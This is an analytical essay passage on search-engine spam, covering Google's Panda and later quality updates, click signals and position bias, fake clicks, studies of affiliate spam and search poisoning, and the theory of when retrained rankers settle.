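Google applied the judgement to whole sites. In May 2011 it warned publishers that poor pages in one part of a site could lower the ranking of the rest, and advised them to improve, merge or remove those pages. A publisher who adds a cheap article risks only the money spent on it if the engine demotes pages individually, but also risks the income from the site's good pages if the engine demotes whole sites. Site-wide demotion therefore discourages content farming on established sites, but it can also lower the ranking of careful articles on a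 site with a neglected discussion forum.

In April 2011, Google extended Panda to English-language searches worldwide, and new signals in that version affected a further 2% or so of American queries, compared with 11.8% at the February launch. In August, Google's *High-quality sites algorithm launched in additional languages* (2011) reported an effect on 6–9% of queries in most languages. This was lower than the February figure, even though Ntoulas and colleagues had judged about 25% of French pages and 22% of German ones to be spam, well above the English share. The two measures need not agree, because Google counted queries whose results changed and the researchers counted pages. Content farms may also have concentrated on English, where each article could reach more readers and advertisers.

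By outside estimates, Panda's February launch did eHow little damage, but the site lost much of its visibility in April, when Google extended the update to more of what it called the "long tail" of low-quality sites. Demand Media had revenue of $253 million in 2010, and Fortune's *Analysts like Demand Media its writers not so much* (2011) called Panda the company's "moment of reckoning". Its market value had once topped $2 billion. By December 2013 it was worth about a quarter of its peak and had gone through several rounds of layoffs that year, according to ArnoldIT's *Demand Media and the Decline of the Content Farm* (2013).

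Panda's direct cost to Demand was probably much smaller than that fall. eHow brought in 21% of the company's revenue, according to CBS News' figures from the 2010 filing. If revenue follows traffic, losing half of eHow's visitors from Google would have cut Demand's revenue by about 6%. But investors had been paying for growth, which depended on readers finding each new article through Google. According to CJR, Demand projected a return of $1.58 on every dollar it had spent on written content in one quarter of 2008. At that rate, a 37% fall in an article's earnings would wipe out the profit. A farm that pays $18 an article cannot respond by making seven times as many, so a fairly crude demotion could do to Demand what Ntoulas and colleagues had hoped to do to spam in general.

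### Helpful content, and reputations for rent

Google kept adjusting Panda for years and later made it part of its core ranking. In August 2022 it launched the helpful content update, which also judged the text of whole sites. A machine-learning classifier estimated how much of a site consisted of pages written for search engines rather than readers. If the share was high, Google lowered the ranking of all the site's pages, including the good ones. As with Penguin's slow refreshes, a site's rank depended partly on its past. A demotion could last for months after the owner removed the offending pages, because Google wanted to see that they did not come back.

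Google extended the system to all languages in December 2022 and released a new version of the classifier in September 2023. In its guidance, Google had at first asked for content written "by people, for people", but from September 2023 it asked only that content be made for people. By then, language models could write passable articles for a fraction of what Demand had paid, and Google had decided to judge content regardless of how publishers produced it.

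In March 2024 Google announced that it had absorbed the helpful content system into its core ranking, where several signals replaced the single one. It also introduced three spam policies. The first prohibits "scaled content abuse", the production of many pages mainly to gain rank. Unlike an older rule on automatically generated text, it applies whether people, programs or both wrote the pages, because Google could no longer always tell who or what had written them.

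The second policy covers expired domains. When a school or charity lets its web address lapse, a spammer can buy it and put casino pages there, hoping they will rank on the previous owner's reputation. The third covers respected sites that publish another company's pages to help them rank, such as an educational site carrying reviews of payday loans. Google calls this site reputation abuse and gave publishers two months to stop. Both schemes exploit the practice of scoring whole sites, which had made Panda a strong deterrent but also made a site with a good score worth buying or renting.

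In April 2024, Google reported that its March changes, together with earlier work, had reduced low-quality, unoriginal content in its results by 45%, compared with the 40% it had expected. It did not publish the measurements behind either number. Its August 2025 spam update took nearly four weeks to roll out worldwide. Google did not say what share of queries the update affected, so outsiders cannot compare its reach with that of Panda, which affected 11.8% of queries.

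### Honest sites among the demoted

Owners of small sites have complained about these classifiers from the beginning. 9to5Google's *Google explains what its Panda algorithm is looking for* reported that some smaller sites, including ones with a lot of advertising, had trouble appearing in results after Panda. The complaints became much louder after September 2023. In February 2024, HouseFresh, a small site that buys and tests air purifiers, published a long account of losing its place in search results to large magazines whose recommendations showed little sign of testing. Giant Freakin Robot, an entertainment site, closed that November, and its owner, Joshua Tyler, blamed the closure on the loss of visitors from Google.

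Google usually replies that a fall in rank does not mean a site has done anything wrong, because other pages may suit the query better. In August 2024 it said that a new core update took account of creators' feedback and aimed to show more small and independent sites with useful, original work. In October it invited a group of affected publishers to its headquarters. According to Tyler, who attended, Google's staff told them there was nothing wrong with their sites but could not promise that their traffic would return.

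These cases cannot show how often Google demotes good sites by mistake, because owners who lost traffic write about it while those who gained seldom do, and someone can work honestly and still make a poor site. If Tyler's account is right, though, Google itself thought it had demoted some good sites. Larger publishers have objected as well. In November 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether the site reputation policy unfairly demotes news publishers that carry commercial partners' pages. Google called the investigation misguided and defended the policy as protection against spam.

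Some errors of this kind are unavoidable, and they matter more as a classifier succeeds in deterring spam. When 13.8% of pages were spam, about one in eleven of the pages that Ntoulas and colleagues' decision trees flagged was honest. If spam fell to 2% of pages and the trees' error rates stayed the same, they would correctly flag 1.7 of every hundred pages and wrongly flag 1.3, so 43% of the flagged pages would be honest. If spam kept falling and the engine kept the same threshold, most of the pages it flagged would soon be honest.

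Mistaken demotions also change the data for the next round of training. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 small review sites, half are good. The classifier demotes all the bad ones and a fifth of the good ones. The owners of the bad sites reopen under new names at little cost. The 100 demoted good sites close because testing products is expensive and they have lost their income. The next crawl contains 400 good sites and 500 bad ones, and after another round there are 320 good and 500 bad. The share of good sites has fallen from 50% to 39%. A retrained classifier now has stronger statistical grounds for demoting any small review site, and may demote a larger share of the good ones next time.

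This is another case of withdrawal, here caused by the ranker's own mistakes. Outside labels alone cannot correct it. Even if human testers judged every surviving site correctly, the training data would still contain fewer good small sites than before. The engine's error figures could even improve, because they would no longer include the sites it had misjudged.

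## Are clicks a safer signal than links and text?

Publishers write their own pages and can build or buy links, but the clicks in a search engine's logs come mostly from other people. Each click follows a search on the engine's own site, and the engine records when it happened. To fake demand for a page, a publisher has to produce searches and clicks that look like those of many unconnected people. The publisher also has to keep producing them, because Google's Navboost table drops clicks after 13 months, whereas a link farm can stay online for years.

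Clicks are also useful because they reflect what readers thought. Eric Lehman, who worked on ranking at Google for over 17 years, explained this when testifying in the antitrust case in September 2023. A person can tell whether a page answers a query by reading it. Computers could not read, so Google showed pages to people and recorded how they reacted. One of Lehman's slide decks compared about 100 billion clicks with about a million scores from paid human raters, or 100,000 clicks for every score. A pattern found in only a few of the raters' scores may appear in hundreds of thousands of clicks.

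But searchers choose among results that the engine has already selected and ranked, so their clicks, unlike the raters' scores, are not outside labels.

### Dividing by the chance of being seen

Position bias is the tendency of people to click a result because of where it stands on the page, apart from how well it answers the query. They start at the top, often stop at the first result that will do, and tend to trust the engine's order. A simple model splits the chance of a click in two:

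chance of a click = e(k) × r

Here e(k) is the chance that a searcher examines position k, and r is the chance that someone who examines the result clicks it. The ranker needs r, but clicks measure only the product of e(k) and r, so the ranker has to divide by e(k). Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel based a method for training rankers on this principle in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2017).

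Suppose 1,000 people make the same search. Page A, in first place, gets 400 clicks, and page B, in second place, gets 250. If everyone examines the first result and 56% examine the second, dividing each page's clicks by the share of people who examined it gives 400/1 = 400 for A and 250/0.56 ≈ 446 for B. B is the better result, although A has 60% more clicks.

An engine that sorted by raw clicks would leave A on top. If it had started with B on top, B would get 446 clicks and A would get 0.56 × 400 = 224, so the engine would keep that order too. Both orders are performatively stable for this engine, but putting B on top serves searchers better, with a total of 670 clicks rather than 650. The loss is small here because the pages are of similar quality. If the page on top were much worse, raw clicks would eventually show the mistake.

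The correction works poorly far down the list. If one searcher in 500 examines position 30, a single click there counts as 500, so each click changes the estimate sharply. For a page that the engine never shows, the calculation is zero divided by zero. The engine also needs e(k), which it can't estimate from a ranking that never changes, because the first page's extra clicks could come from its position or its quality.

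### How far position moves clicks

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a general measure of how far a firm can change people's behaviour through its algorithms. Performative power is the largest average change that any action from a given set could cause:

P = the maximum over actions f of the average distance between z and z_f

In this formula, z is a participant's current data, and z_f is what that data would be if the firm took action f. For a search engine, z could record which result a person clicks, and f could be a small change in the scores used to rank results.

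Hardt and colleagues proved that P is at least as large as the effect of position, which is how much the chance that someone clicks the top item changes when it trades places with the second. Suppose the firm can change its scores enough to swap the top two items for everyone. Because the firm could make this swap, P is at least as large as the change the swap would cause, which includes the clicks lost by the top item. The proof assumes that what the firm shows one person does not affect what another person clicks. That is reasonable for a single search, but less so over months if the engine uses one person's clicks to rank results for the next.

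The theorem lets researchers reuse older measurements of position effects. In search advertising data from a 2015 study by Narayanan and Kalyanam, an ad in the first slot received 0.0048 more clicks per showing than in the second, a 21% increase over the second slot's average of 0.0233. The absolute increase is small, fewer than five extra clicks per thousand showings, because few people click any particular ad.

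Performative power also limits how much a firm can gain by steering people. If this power is low, a model fitted to the data the firm already observes will have close to the lowest error the firm could achieve, so a stable model is also nearly optimal. High power makes a larger gap in error between stable and optimal models possible, but does not prove that one exists.

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, ran an experiment on ordinary search results without Google's cooperation. Their Chrome extension hid each results page for about 40 milliseconds while it applied a randomly chosen arrangement. Some arrangements kept the engine's order, while others swapped two of the top three results, hid advertisements or shopping boxes, or did both. Anyone who repeated a search saw the same arrangement. The extension recorded the position of each click but not the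 query or the site visited. From September 2023 to January 2024 it collected 56,971 clicks from 85 people, of which 45,625 remained after cleaning.

Google's first result drew 43% of clicks in its usual place, 24% when moved to second place (a loss of 44%), and about 16% in third. The usual second result lost 39% of its clicks when it moved to third. These losses are much larger than in the advertising data, where an ad that moved from the first slot to the second would lose roughly 17%. Where Google normally showed a shopping box, the first result got 66% fewer clicks in second place on a page with ads and boxes than at the top of a page without them.

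The 56% in the earlier example comes from this experiment, since 24 is 56% of 43. The experiment also shows a weakness in the simple model, in which a page's clicks depend only on its own position and quality. When the third result took the place of the first, the second result gained clicks without moving, presumably because fewer people had already found what they wanted above it. The 56% therefore mixes the chance that people look at the second result with the chance that the first has already satisfied them. An engine that divided the second result's clicks by 0.56 for every search would overrate pages below weak results and underrate pages below strong ones.

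In every order that Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested, the result shown first got the most clicks on average. They concluded that all these rankings were close to performatively stable. By their evidence, Google's own order was still the best, because its usual first result got more clicks in the top position than other results did when the extension moved them there. Raw clicks therefore contain information about quality, but an engine has to compare different orders to extract it.

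The participants were people the researchers knew or had contacted by email, so they do not represent all searchers. Only about 600 searches were on Bing, where the effect seemed larger but the estimate was rough. For Google, the European Commission had reported a similar loss for a two-place drop in British data, so the result is less likely to reflect an unusual group. The experiment measured immediate responses to a rearranged page but did not test what would happen if Google retrained its ranker on the resulting clicks.

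The Commission had been interested because of Google's own price-comparison service. In 2017 it fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring that service over rivals, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues used their figures to estimate the possible effect on such a rival. Suppose it gets 80% of its visitors from Google, 70% of them while it ranks first or second, and would lose an average of 53% of those if Google rearranged the page. Google could then redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30%, of the rival's traffic. A publisher with that much at stake has good reason to try to influence its ranking, including by faking clicks if clicks help determine it.

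### What Google's engineers said about clicks

People in the SEO trade argued for years about whether clicks affected Google's ranking at all. The antitrust case showed that they did, though the evidence on the details varies in strength.

Lehman confirmed under oath that some of Google's ranking components are machine-learning systems trained on user data, which includes clicks and other actions on the results page. Lehman also agreed that such data may change the scores of individual results. In a 2017 slide deck, Lehman had described search as a dialogue in which Google gives some knowledge with every query and gets a little back, and wrote that "After a few hundred billion rounds, we start looking pretty smart". Lehman called this the most effective way Google learned. In court, Lehman said this was true when the deck was written, but that some later systems needed much less user data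 or none. Lehman had left Google before testifying but still had some financial interest in the company, through a spouse who worked at YouTube and received company stock.

Lehman was also sceptical of refining click counts by measuring how long a visitor stays. A short click, after which the visitor soon returns to the results, generally suggests a worse page than a long one, but Lehman called the connection fairly weak. Someone who wants a phone number may find it in seconds and leave satisfied, while a video can hold people for five minutes partly because the presenter keeps asking them to subscribe.

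Most of the public detail about Navboost comes from engineers' calls in 2025, which were not sworn testimony. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's published notes of Nayak's call, Google can divide the table's counts by location and device type, and can look up either the pages people clicked for a query or the queries that led to a page. Nayak classed Navboost as a traditional signal. Lehman had made the same general point in court, that not every system that learns from users involves machine learning. A table like this can adapt to new behaviour as Google adds new counts and drops old ones, without anyone training a model.

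The court's findings carry more weight than the notes. Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs* (2025) quotes the relevant passages of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). According to the opinion, 13 months of Navboost data is equivalent to over 17 years of Bing's data, so Google collects it nearly 16 times as fast. The judge also found that Google uses user data to decide which sites to crawl, in what order and how often. Past clicks can therefore influence which pages Google collects as well as how it ranks them. A related system, Glue, draws on a wider record that includes how long people hover over a link, and the court weighed whether rivals should get access to it.

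The court was more cautious about a popularity signal that Kim had said uses data from Chrome, Google's browser. Two exhibits suggested that the signal uses visits recorded by Chrome and links between pages. But the plaintiffs had offered no testimony about it, and the judge declined to order data sharing on an uncertain record. Search Engine Roundtable cautions that statements in court documents do not establish what Google Search uses today.

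According to Search Engine Land's *Former Googler*, which relied on a reporter's posts from the courtroom, Lehman said that Google tries to avoid confirming its use of user data in ranking. This supports the claim that Google used such data and was evasive about it, but SEO practitioners went further and took it as definitive proof that Google had lied about clicks for all of its 25 years. The statement does not show what Google did in any particular year, or that a page will rise simply because a larger share of searchers click it. Leaked documents do not show this either, because they name components of the ranking system but, as Kim pointed out in the notes published by the U.S. Department of Justice, omit the curves and thresholds that determine their effect.

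The reporter was unsure why Google had been so guarded, but thought the company did not want people to believe they could manipulate the results.

### Fake clicks

According to notes of the call, Nayak, a senior engineer who had supervised Lehman, said Google avoids simply predicting clicks because they are "easily manipulated" and a poor guide to whether search has become more useful. This counts against the idea that clicks are inherently safe. It is weaker evidence of how much manipulation occurs, because the U.S. Department of Justice's public version of the notes gives no figures for fake clicks and does not explain how Google filters them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the filters catch most fake clicks or very few.

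Publishers can pay people to search and click, or write programs that do so. They can also get misleading clicks from genuine searchers by giving a page a title that overstates its content. A filter for automated traffic would not catch these clicks. Measuring the length of visits helps, since disappointed readers leave quickly, but a publisher can lengthen visits by putting the answer at the bottom of a long page.

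Fake clicks distort a page's click count more when the page gets few genuine ones. Suppose a publisher fakes 50 clicks a month on a page. The fakes add 1% to the count if the query brings the page 5,000 genuine clicks, but multiply it by eleven if the query brings only five. Rare queries are therefore the easiest to corrupt, though each is worth less to the publisher. A smaller search engine is more exposed for the same reason. If it receives a sixteenth as many genuine clicks for a query, the same 50 fakes distort its counts sixteen times as much.

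Correcting for position can make the problem worse. If 5% of searchers examine tenth place, the correction counts each click there as 20, so 50 fake clicks on the tenth result have the same effect as 1,000 on the first. An engine can limit the damage by capping the weight of any one click, say at five. But the cap also reduces the credit a good page in tenth place gets from honest clicks, and the correction was meant to provide that credit. To some extent the engine has to choose between entrenching its old rankings and relying on a few clicks that may be fake.

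### Showing untested pages on purpose

No correction can help a page that nobody sees, so an engine may have to show some pages before it has evidence that they deserve it. In *Shuffling a Stacked Deck* (2005), Pandey and colleagues, including Cho and Roy, proposed mixing a small number of little-visited pages into the results at random, so that good ones could attract attention without waiting years to become popular. Searchers would get somewhat worse results now in return for better ones later. In their analysis and simulations, a modest amount of randomness improved the average quality of results over time, but too much lowered it.

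The click shares from the browser experiment give a rough idea of how many clicks an engine would lose today by testing a new page. Suppose people make a query 100,000 times a year and the engine puts one untested page on top in 400 of those searches. The usual first result drops to second place and loses 19 clicks per hundred searches, or 76 in all, out of roughly 43,000 a year. If the untested page is worthless, those 76 clicks are most of the loss. The test measures how often people click the page when they can easily see it, with a standard error of about two percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish a page that 30% of searchers would click from one that 20% would.

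But if a hundred untested pages are waiting, testing each of them 400 times would take 40% of the year's searches. For a query that people make 100 times a year, testing a single page would take every search for four years. Randomisation is therefore practical mainly for common queries, where an engine already has plenty of clicks.

Spammers can also exploit these trials. If every new page has the same chance of a trial, someone who publishes a thousand pages gets a thousand chances, much as every page in a link farm received a baseline share of PageRank. The engine can restrict trials to pages that pass a quality test, but the kind of classifier this requires sometimes demotes good small sites, which would then miss their trial as well.

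Engines can disrupt searchers less by swapping only neighbouring results, an idea that Radlinski and Joachims explored in *Minimally Invasive Randomization* (2006). People seem to tolerate small changes. In an initial test of the browser extension, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found no sign that users noticed the swaps. By contrast, an experiment on Bing in the European Commission's case had to stop after a week because the results had become too poor. But small swaps mostly compare pages that already rank well. A good page in fiftieth place would have to move up one place at a time, in a part of the list that hardly anyone reads.

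Google also tests ranking changes on live traffic, according to Lehman's testimony, by showing a change to some of its users and observing how they respond. This lets it compare what people do under two rankings, which logs from a single ranking don't allow. But the results sometimes disagreed with the scores of human raters. Lehman regarded the raters' score as the best single measure of search quality, and said that most ranking changes in the last few years before leaving Google had aimed to raise it. Google therefore learned from clicks on an enormous scale but relied largely on outside labels to decide whether a change was an improvement. The raters' score also needed monitoring, because engineers could use what Lehman called "little games" to raise it without making search more useful.

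## How long did the gains from ranking updates last?

Google tests a ranking change on some of its users before launching it, but the test runs on pages that publishers wrote for the old ranking. An update can pass the test and still lose its benefit a few months later, once publishers have reacted. Measuring how long an improvement lasts requires repeating the same searches for months or years.

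### A year of product searches

Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is Google Getting Worse?*, tracked search results for product reviews. They compiled 7,392 queries such as "best headphones" and "best anvils" and collected the top 20 results for each from Startpage (a privacy service that passes on Google's results), Bing and DuckDuckGo, whose results were nearly the same as Bing's. They first ran the searches on 24 August 2022, then repeated them about every two weeks from 26 October 2022 to 19 September 2023. Google made eleven substantial updates to its ranking during the study.

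Their main measure was affiliate links, which earn the publisher a commission when a reader clicks through to a shop or buys something. An honest tester can make a living from such links, but a review by someone who has never touched the product can earn just as much if it ranks high enough. For comparison, the researchers ran the same queries on ChatNoir, a research engine that searches a crawl of the 200 million most popular web pages. It matches words with the BM25 formula and ignores the subtler signals that commercial engines use. The researchers also manually classified the sites that appeared most often.

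| | Pages with affiliate links | Pages that look like reviews | Spam among the most frequent sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startpage (Google) | 29% | 54% | 9% |
| Bing | 42% | 59% | 23% |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% | 59% | 31% |
| ChatNoir | 18% | 39% | 3% |
| The whole crawl | 2.35% | 7% | – |

What people search for explains most of the gap between 29% and 2.35%. People who search for the best headphones want reviews, and reviews tend to carry affiliate links. Google's results had about 12 times the crawl's share of affiliate pages and nearly 8 times its share of reviews, which leaves a factor of about 1.6 that the larger share of reviews doesn't explain. For Bing, the remaining factor is about 2.1.

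On average, across millions of results from Startpage and Bing, pages near the top had more affiliate links, more text and more repetitive wording than pages near the bottom. None of these measures could predict where a particular page would rank.

### Falls and recoveries

To follow the most commercial pages over time, Bevendorff and colleagues tracked the 95th percentile of affiliate links per page, the number that only one page in twenty exceeds. In Google's results, this number fell sharply between the first two collections, after a helpful content update in August 2022 and a product reviews update in September. It fell again after an update in February 2023 and slightly after another in April, but rose slowly between updates.

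Most spam sites tended to vanish from Google's results immediately after an update or within two weeks, and most had shut down by the last collection. A few of the larger ones, such as findthisbest.com, stayed through several collections and often disappeared only temporarily. New sites also entered the 30 most frequent. The most common newcomers were magazines, which suggested to the researchers that adding a section of cheap reviews to a respected title had become a good business. Google's 2024 policy on site reputation abuse dealt with a related practice.

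Bing changed the most. Between February and August 2023 its 95th percentile fell by almost 70%, from a much higher starting point. The number of its results with one to ten affiliate links fell by only about a fifth over the study, from almost 20,000 per collection to about 16,000, so Bing mainly lost the extreme cases. Microsoft discloses less about its updates than Google does, and the researchers could not tell whether it had cracked down on spam or benefited from Google's updates, which may have driven some spam sites out of business. If the second explanation is right, one engine's updates can change the web that its rivals rank.

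The vocabulary of the pages became more repetitive on every engine during the year. The researchers measured this by dividing the number of different words on a page by the total number of words. They concluded that overall quality may not have improved, even where spam had declined. This is weak evidence, because the ratio also falls as pages get longer and common words recur, and because a repetitive review can still be accurate.

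### Did Google get worse?

Bevendorff and colleagues described three trends that their data might show. Spam would increase over the year and quality would decline if search engines were losing to spammers, and the opposite would happen if the engines were winning. If neither side had a lasting advantage, spam would leave the results after an update and return as publishers adjusted. The researchers thought the third trend was most likely because affiliate links had repeatedly fallen and recovered, though they credited all the engines with some success.

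The data fit that description, but they do not rule out slow progress by Google. Its results contained less affiliate spam at the end of the study than at the beginning, and if Google were slowly winning, spam could also drop at each update and only partly recover. It is also hard to tell which changes the updates caused. There were eleven updates in 56 weeks, about one every five weeks, and an update can take two weeks to roll out, so almost any change in fortnightly data will fall close to one. The largest drop is the least well documented, because the researchers had collected data only once before it and did not collect again for two months.

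Google may have made a more general change in late August 2023. Until then, pages had on average about 0.2 more affiliate links for each step up the ranking, or nearly four more in first place than in twentieth. In the last two collections, the difference shrank to 0.07 per step, or a little over one link between first and twentieth place. The study ended before anyone could see whether this would last.

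Some reporters drew a much simpler conclusion, as in 404 Media's *Google Search Really Has Gotten Worse, Researchers Find*. TechRadar's *Google search might be getting worse* called the answer "essentially a resounding 'yes'". The reporters had some basis for this, since the researchers had written that search engines "seem to lose the cat-and-mouse game". But finding a large amount of affiliate content in the results doesn't show that they were getting worse over time. Search Engine Land's *New research study asks if Google Search is getting worse* correctly reported that Google's results had improved somewhat.

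The study covers only one year, so it cannot show whether Google was worse in 2023 than in 2013. It also covers only one kind of search, which the researchers chose because they considered it especially vulnerable. They measured quality indirectly, through affiliate links and vocabulary, and did not ask readers whether the reviews had helped them choose a product.

### Hacked sites and counterfeit shops

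Even the two researchers who classified the review sites sometimes disagreed about which were spam. Security researchers have measured search results that are easier to judge because they lead users to criminals.

In *A Nearly Four-Year Longitudinal Study of Search-Engine Poisoning*, Leontiadis, Moore and Christin (2014) tracked 218 drug-related queries on Google from April 2010 to September 2013. They looked for hacked websites, such as a university parking office's site, which ranked well because of their owners' reputations. The hacked sites redirected visitors who arrived from a drug search to unlicensed pharmacies. Other visitors saw the normal page, so the owners often noticed nothing.

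In the month after Google launched Panda in February 2011, the share of results that redirected people in this way fell by 2.3 percentage points. Between April and June it rose by 15.5 points, so the gain was gone within about four months. Leontiadis and colleagues concluded that attackers had found a way around the update. They may be right, but Google had designed Panda to demote content farms, and attackers may instead have hacked more sites that spring.

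The share of results that redirected rose from around 30% in late 2010 to nearly 60% in late 2012. Some of that rise may be an artefact, because the researchers improved their crawler in April 2012 to detect more kinds of redirect. The share then fell by roughly 20 points in 2013. By then the main browsers had begun to encrypt searches, which hid visitors' search terms from hacked sites, but Leontiadis and colleagues do not claim that encryption caused the fall. As redirects became rarer, direct links to unlicensed pharmacies became more common, so searchers gained less than the full 20 points.

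Wang, Savage and Voelker (2013), in *Juice*, infiltrated a network of hacked sites they called GR. It averaged only 695 active sites, but for ten days in April 2011 it supplied 58% of the disguised results they found in Google searches on trending topics. Many of the people who clicked ended up on pages selling fake antivirus software. The FBI acted against sellers of this software in June 2011, and from July to October hardly any of GR's sites redirected visitors. Its operator tried selling pirated software and ad clicks, but never returned to the earlier level of activity. This was the longest-lasting effect in the study, and it came from the operator's loss of income rather than a change in ranking. The effect did not spread to other kinds of spam, and redirects from drug searches kept rising until August.

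The market for counterfeit luxury goods gives broader evidence because many sellers competed in it. In *Search + Seizure*, Wang, Der and colleagues (2014) searched Google daily for 16 brands and product types for eight months from November 2013. They traced 58% of the poisoned results to 52 campaigns, each of which used many websites to send shoppers to its own shops. They defined a campaign's peak as the shortest period that contained at least 60% of its poisoned results. Peaks lasted 51.3 days on average and ranged from 4 to 156 days among the larger campaigns.

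The three studies also show how quickly defenders acted and how attackers responded:

| Countermeasure | Time before it took effect | Limits and responses |
|---|---|---|
| Google's malware warnings against GR, 2011 | More than 48 hours | During GR's busiest ten days, poisoned results for a search term nearly tripled within 24 hours of first appearing |
| Cleaning or demotion of hacked sites in drug searches, 2010–13 | 19 days (median) | Hacked sites per 100 results rose from about 1 to nearly 4 |
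| Google's "hacked" labels in searches for luxury goods, 2013–14 | 13 to 32 days on average | Only 2.5% of poisoned results had a label |
| Seizure of counterfeit shops' web addresses, 2013–14 | 48 to 68 days on average | Sellers replaced 187 of 290 shops, on average within 7 or 15 days, depending on which firm had seized them |

Seizures of web addresses do sellers little harm. A shop that trades for 60 days and then takes a week to reopen is open about 90% of the time. A new address costs a few dollars, and seizing one costs 50 to 100 times as much. One seller of fake Chanel bags had moved its customers to a new address before the old one was seized on 11 July 2014.

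Losing rank could hurt sellers more. In mid-December 2013 a campaign known as KEY lost most of its places in Google's top 100, and its shops stopped processing orders. The researchers could not tell whether Google had demoted KEY's pages or its operators had stopped promoting them. But several campaigns were competing for the same searches, and from the start of 2014 another one filled results for Beats headphones using only 95 websites. An engine can therefore stop a particular spammer permanently and still have almost as much spam in its results. Something similar happened with product reviews a decade later, when most of the spam sites shut down but affiliate links recovered between updates.

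### What Google's own figures count

Google's annual spam reports are much more favourable. Google (2020) said that in 2019 it discovered more than 25 billion spammy pages a day and that more than 99% of visits from its results were free of spam. For 2020, Google (2021) reported 40 billion spammy pages a day and estimated that its automated systems helped keep more than 99% of visits free of spam. Google (2022) gave the same percentage for 2021, but for searches instead of visits, and Google (2023) gave it for visits in 2022.

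This does not contradict the product-review study, because Google counts visits across all kinds of search and leaves out spam pages that nobody clicks. If one visit in 500 came from a search for product reviews and half of those visits led to spam, the spam visits would make up 0.1% of all visits, a tenth of the 1% that the 99% figure allows.

Google also decides what counts as spam. In its report on 2021, it includes low-quality product reviews among the problems it works on "besides spam", so many of the thin reviews that worried Bevendorff and colleagues may fall outside the 1%.

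The figure is also too coarse to show whether gains last. Spam could have risen from 0.1% of visits to 0.9%, or fallen by as much, and Google could still have reported "more than 99%" each year.

The number of spam sites that Google catches has risen sharply, and nobody outside Google can tell why. Google reported catching nearly six times as many in 2021 as in 2020, and five times as many in 2022 as in 2021, or almost thirty times as many in two years. Spammers may have built more sites, or Google's detection system, SpamBrain, may have become better at finding them. Google's reports for 2021 and 2022 each mention a 200-fold increase, but the first compares 2021 with Google's early years and the second compares 2022 with 2018, when SpamBrain launched.

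The reports give some evidence about how long gains lasted. Google said it had reduced spam posted by users on other people's sites by 80% in 2018, and that this spam did not grow in 2019. Hacked sites were more persistent. Google described the problem as more stable in 2019 but "still rampant" in 2020, then reported a 70% reduction in 2021 and a tenfold improvement in detection in 2022. Because the measure changes from year to year, we can't tell from these figures how much of each improvement lasted into the next year. The series may have ended, since the newest report Search Engine Roundtable lists under its webspam tag covers 2022.

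### Newer measurements

Some recent data show no clear initial gain that could fade. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) covers a period in which Google completed three core updates and two spam updates, and none seems to have greatly changed the average quality of the sites in its results. Averages can hide improvements in particular groups of searches, such as those where Google had earlier warned of low-quality results. But one search for material on the QAnon conspiracy theory returned it in every crawl.

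Google has continued to release updates. According to *User First Intelligence* (2026), a spam update ran from 18 to 21 August 2026 and another began on 24 September. They started just over five weeks apart, which is about the average interval between the updates of 2022 and 2023.

Some publishers now also try to influence AI systems that answer questions using web pages. *GEOHunter* (2026) describes a network that places articles promoting its clients so that these systems will cite them. For the 111 niche clients with at least fifty placements, the median time between the first and last articles was 862 days. This is much longer than the 51-day peak of the average counterfeit campaign, but it covers a client's whole history, including any breaks, and clients with many articles tend to be long-standing. Stronger evidence is that 57% of these clients had at least one campaign lasting at least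 six months, which they would be unlikely to pay for if they thought the effect disappeared within weeks.

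## When does retraining settle, and did search ranking meet the conditions?

Affiliate spam in Google's results fell after updates and rose again between them. If the ranking and the web had been settling together, each update would have had less to correct than the one before. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles in this way when the loss and the distribution map are well behaved. We can partly tell from the record of web search whether an engine ever met their conditions.

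### The convergence theorem

Two of the conditions concern the loss. It must be smooth, meaning that when the data or the weights change, its slope changes by at most β times as much. It must also be strongly convex, meaning that for every observation, the loss plotted against the weights curves upward like a bowl, with a curvature of at least γ everywhere. Such a bowl has one lowest point, and the more sharply it curves, the less that point moves when the data change.

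The third condition concerns the people who react. The distribution map must be ε-sensitive:

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε × ‖θ − θ′‖

The left side is the earth mover's distance, which is how far the average observation must move to turn one set of data into the other by the shortest route. The right side contains the distance between two sets of weights. If raising a signal's weight by 0.1 leads every publisher to raise that signal by 0.02, ε is 0.2.

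Write G(θ) for the model that comes from refitting on the data θ brings forth, and ρ for εβ/γ. Theorem 3.5 of Perdomo and colleagues states that

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ ρ × ‖θ − θ′‖

If ρ is below 1, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining approaches it from any starting point.

The proof compares two models before and after one round of retraining. Suppose the models start a distance d apart. By the third condition, their data differ by at most εd, and by smoothness this changes the average slope of the loss by at most βεd. The slope is zero at the best fit to the first set of data, so at that same point the slope on the second set is at most βεd. The loss on the second set has a curvature of at least γ, so its lowest point is at most βεd/γ away, which is ρd. Each round therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by ρ or less. When ρ is below 1, the Banach fixed-point theorem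 guarantees a single resting point.

How fast this happens depends heavily on ρ. Retraining needs at most 7 rounds to cut the distance to a hundredth of its starting value if ρ is 0.5, 44 if it is 0.9 and 459 if it is 0.99. Google made eleven substantial updates in the 56 weeks of the product-review study. If every update counted as a full round, then at that pace 7 rounds would take about eight months, 44 over four years and 459 about 45 years. An engine could therefore satisfy the theorem and still look unsettled throughout the time it has been observed.

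### What can happen without the conditions

Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which no stable model exists. The model is a single number θ between 0 and 1, and the outcome it predicts is always 0 if θ is at least ½ and always 1 otherwise. In search, θ could be an engine's estimate of the chance that a link is honest. If the estimate is at least ½, everyone buys links and every link is fake; if it is lower, nobody buys them and every link is honest. An engine that starts at 1 finds only fake links and refits to 0, then finds only honest links and refits to 1, and keeps alternating forever. Its squared error is 1 in every round, the worst possible. An engine that stayed at ½ regardless of the data would have an error of only ¼.

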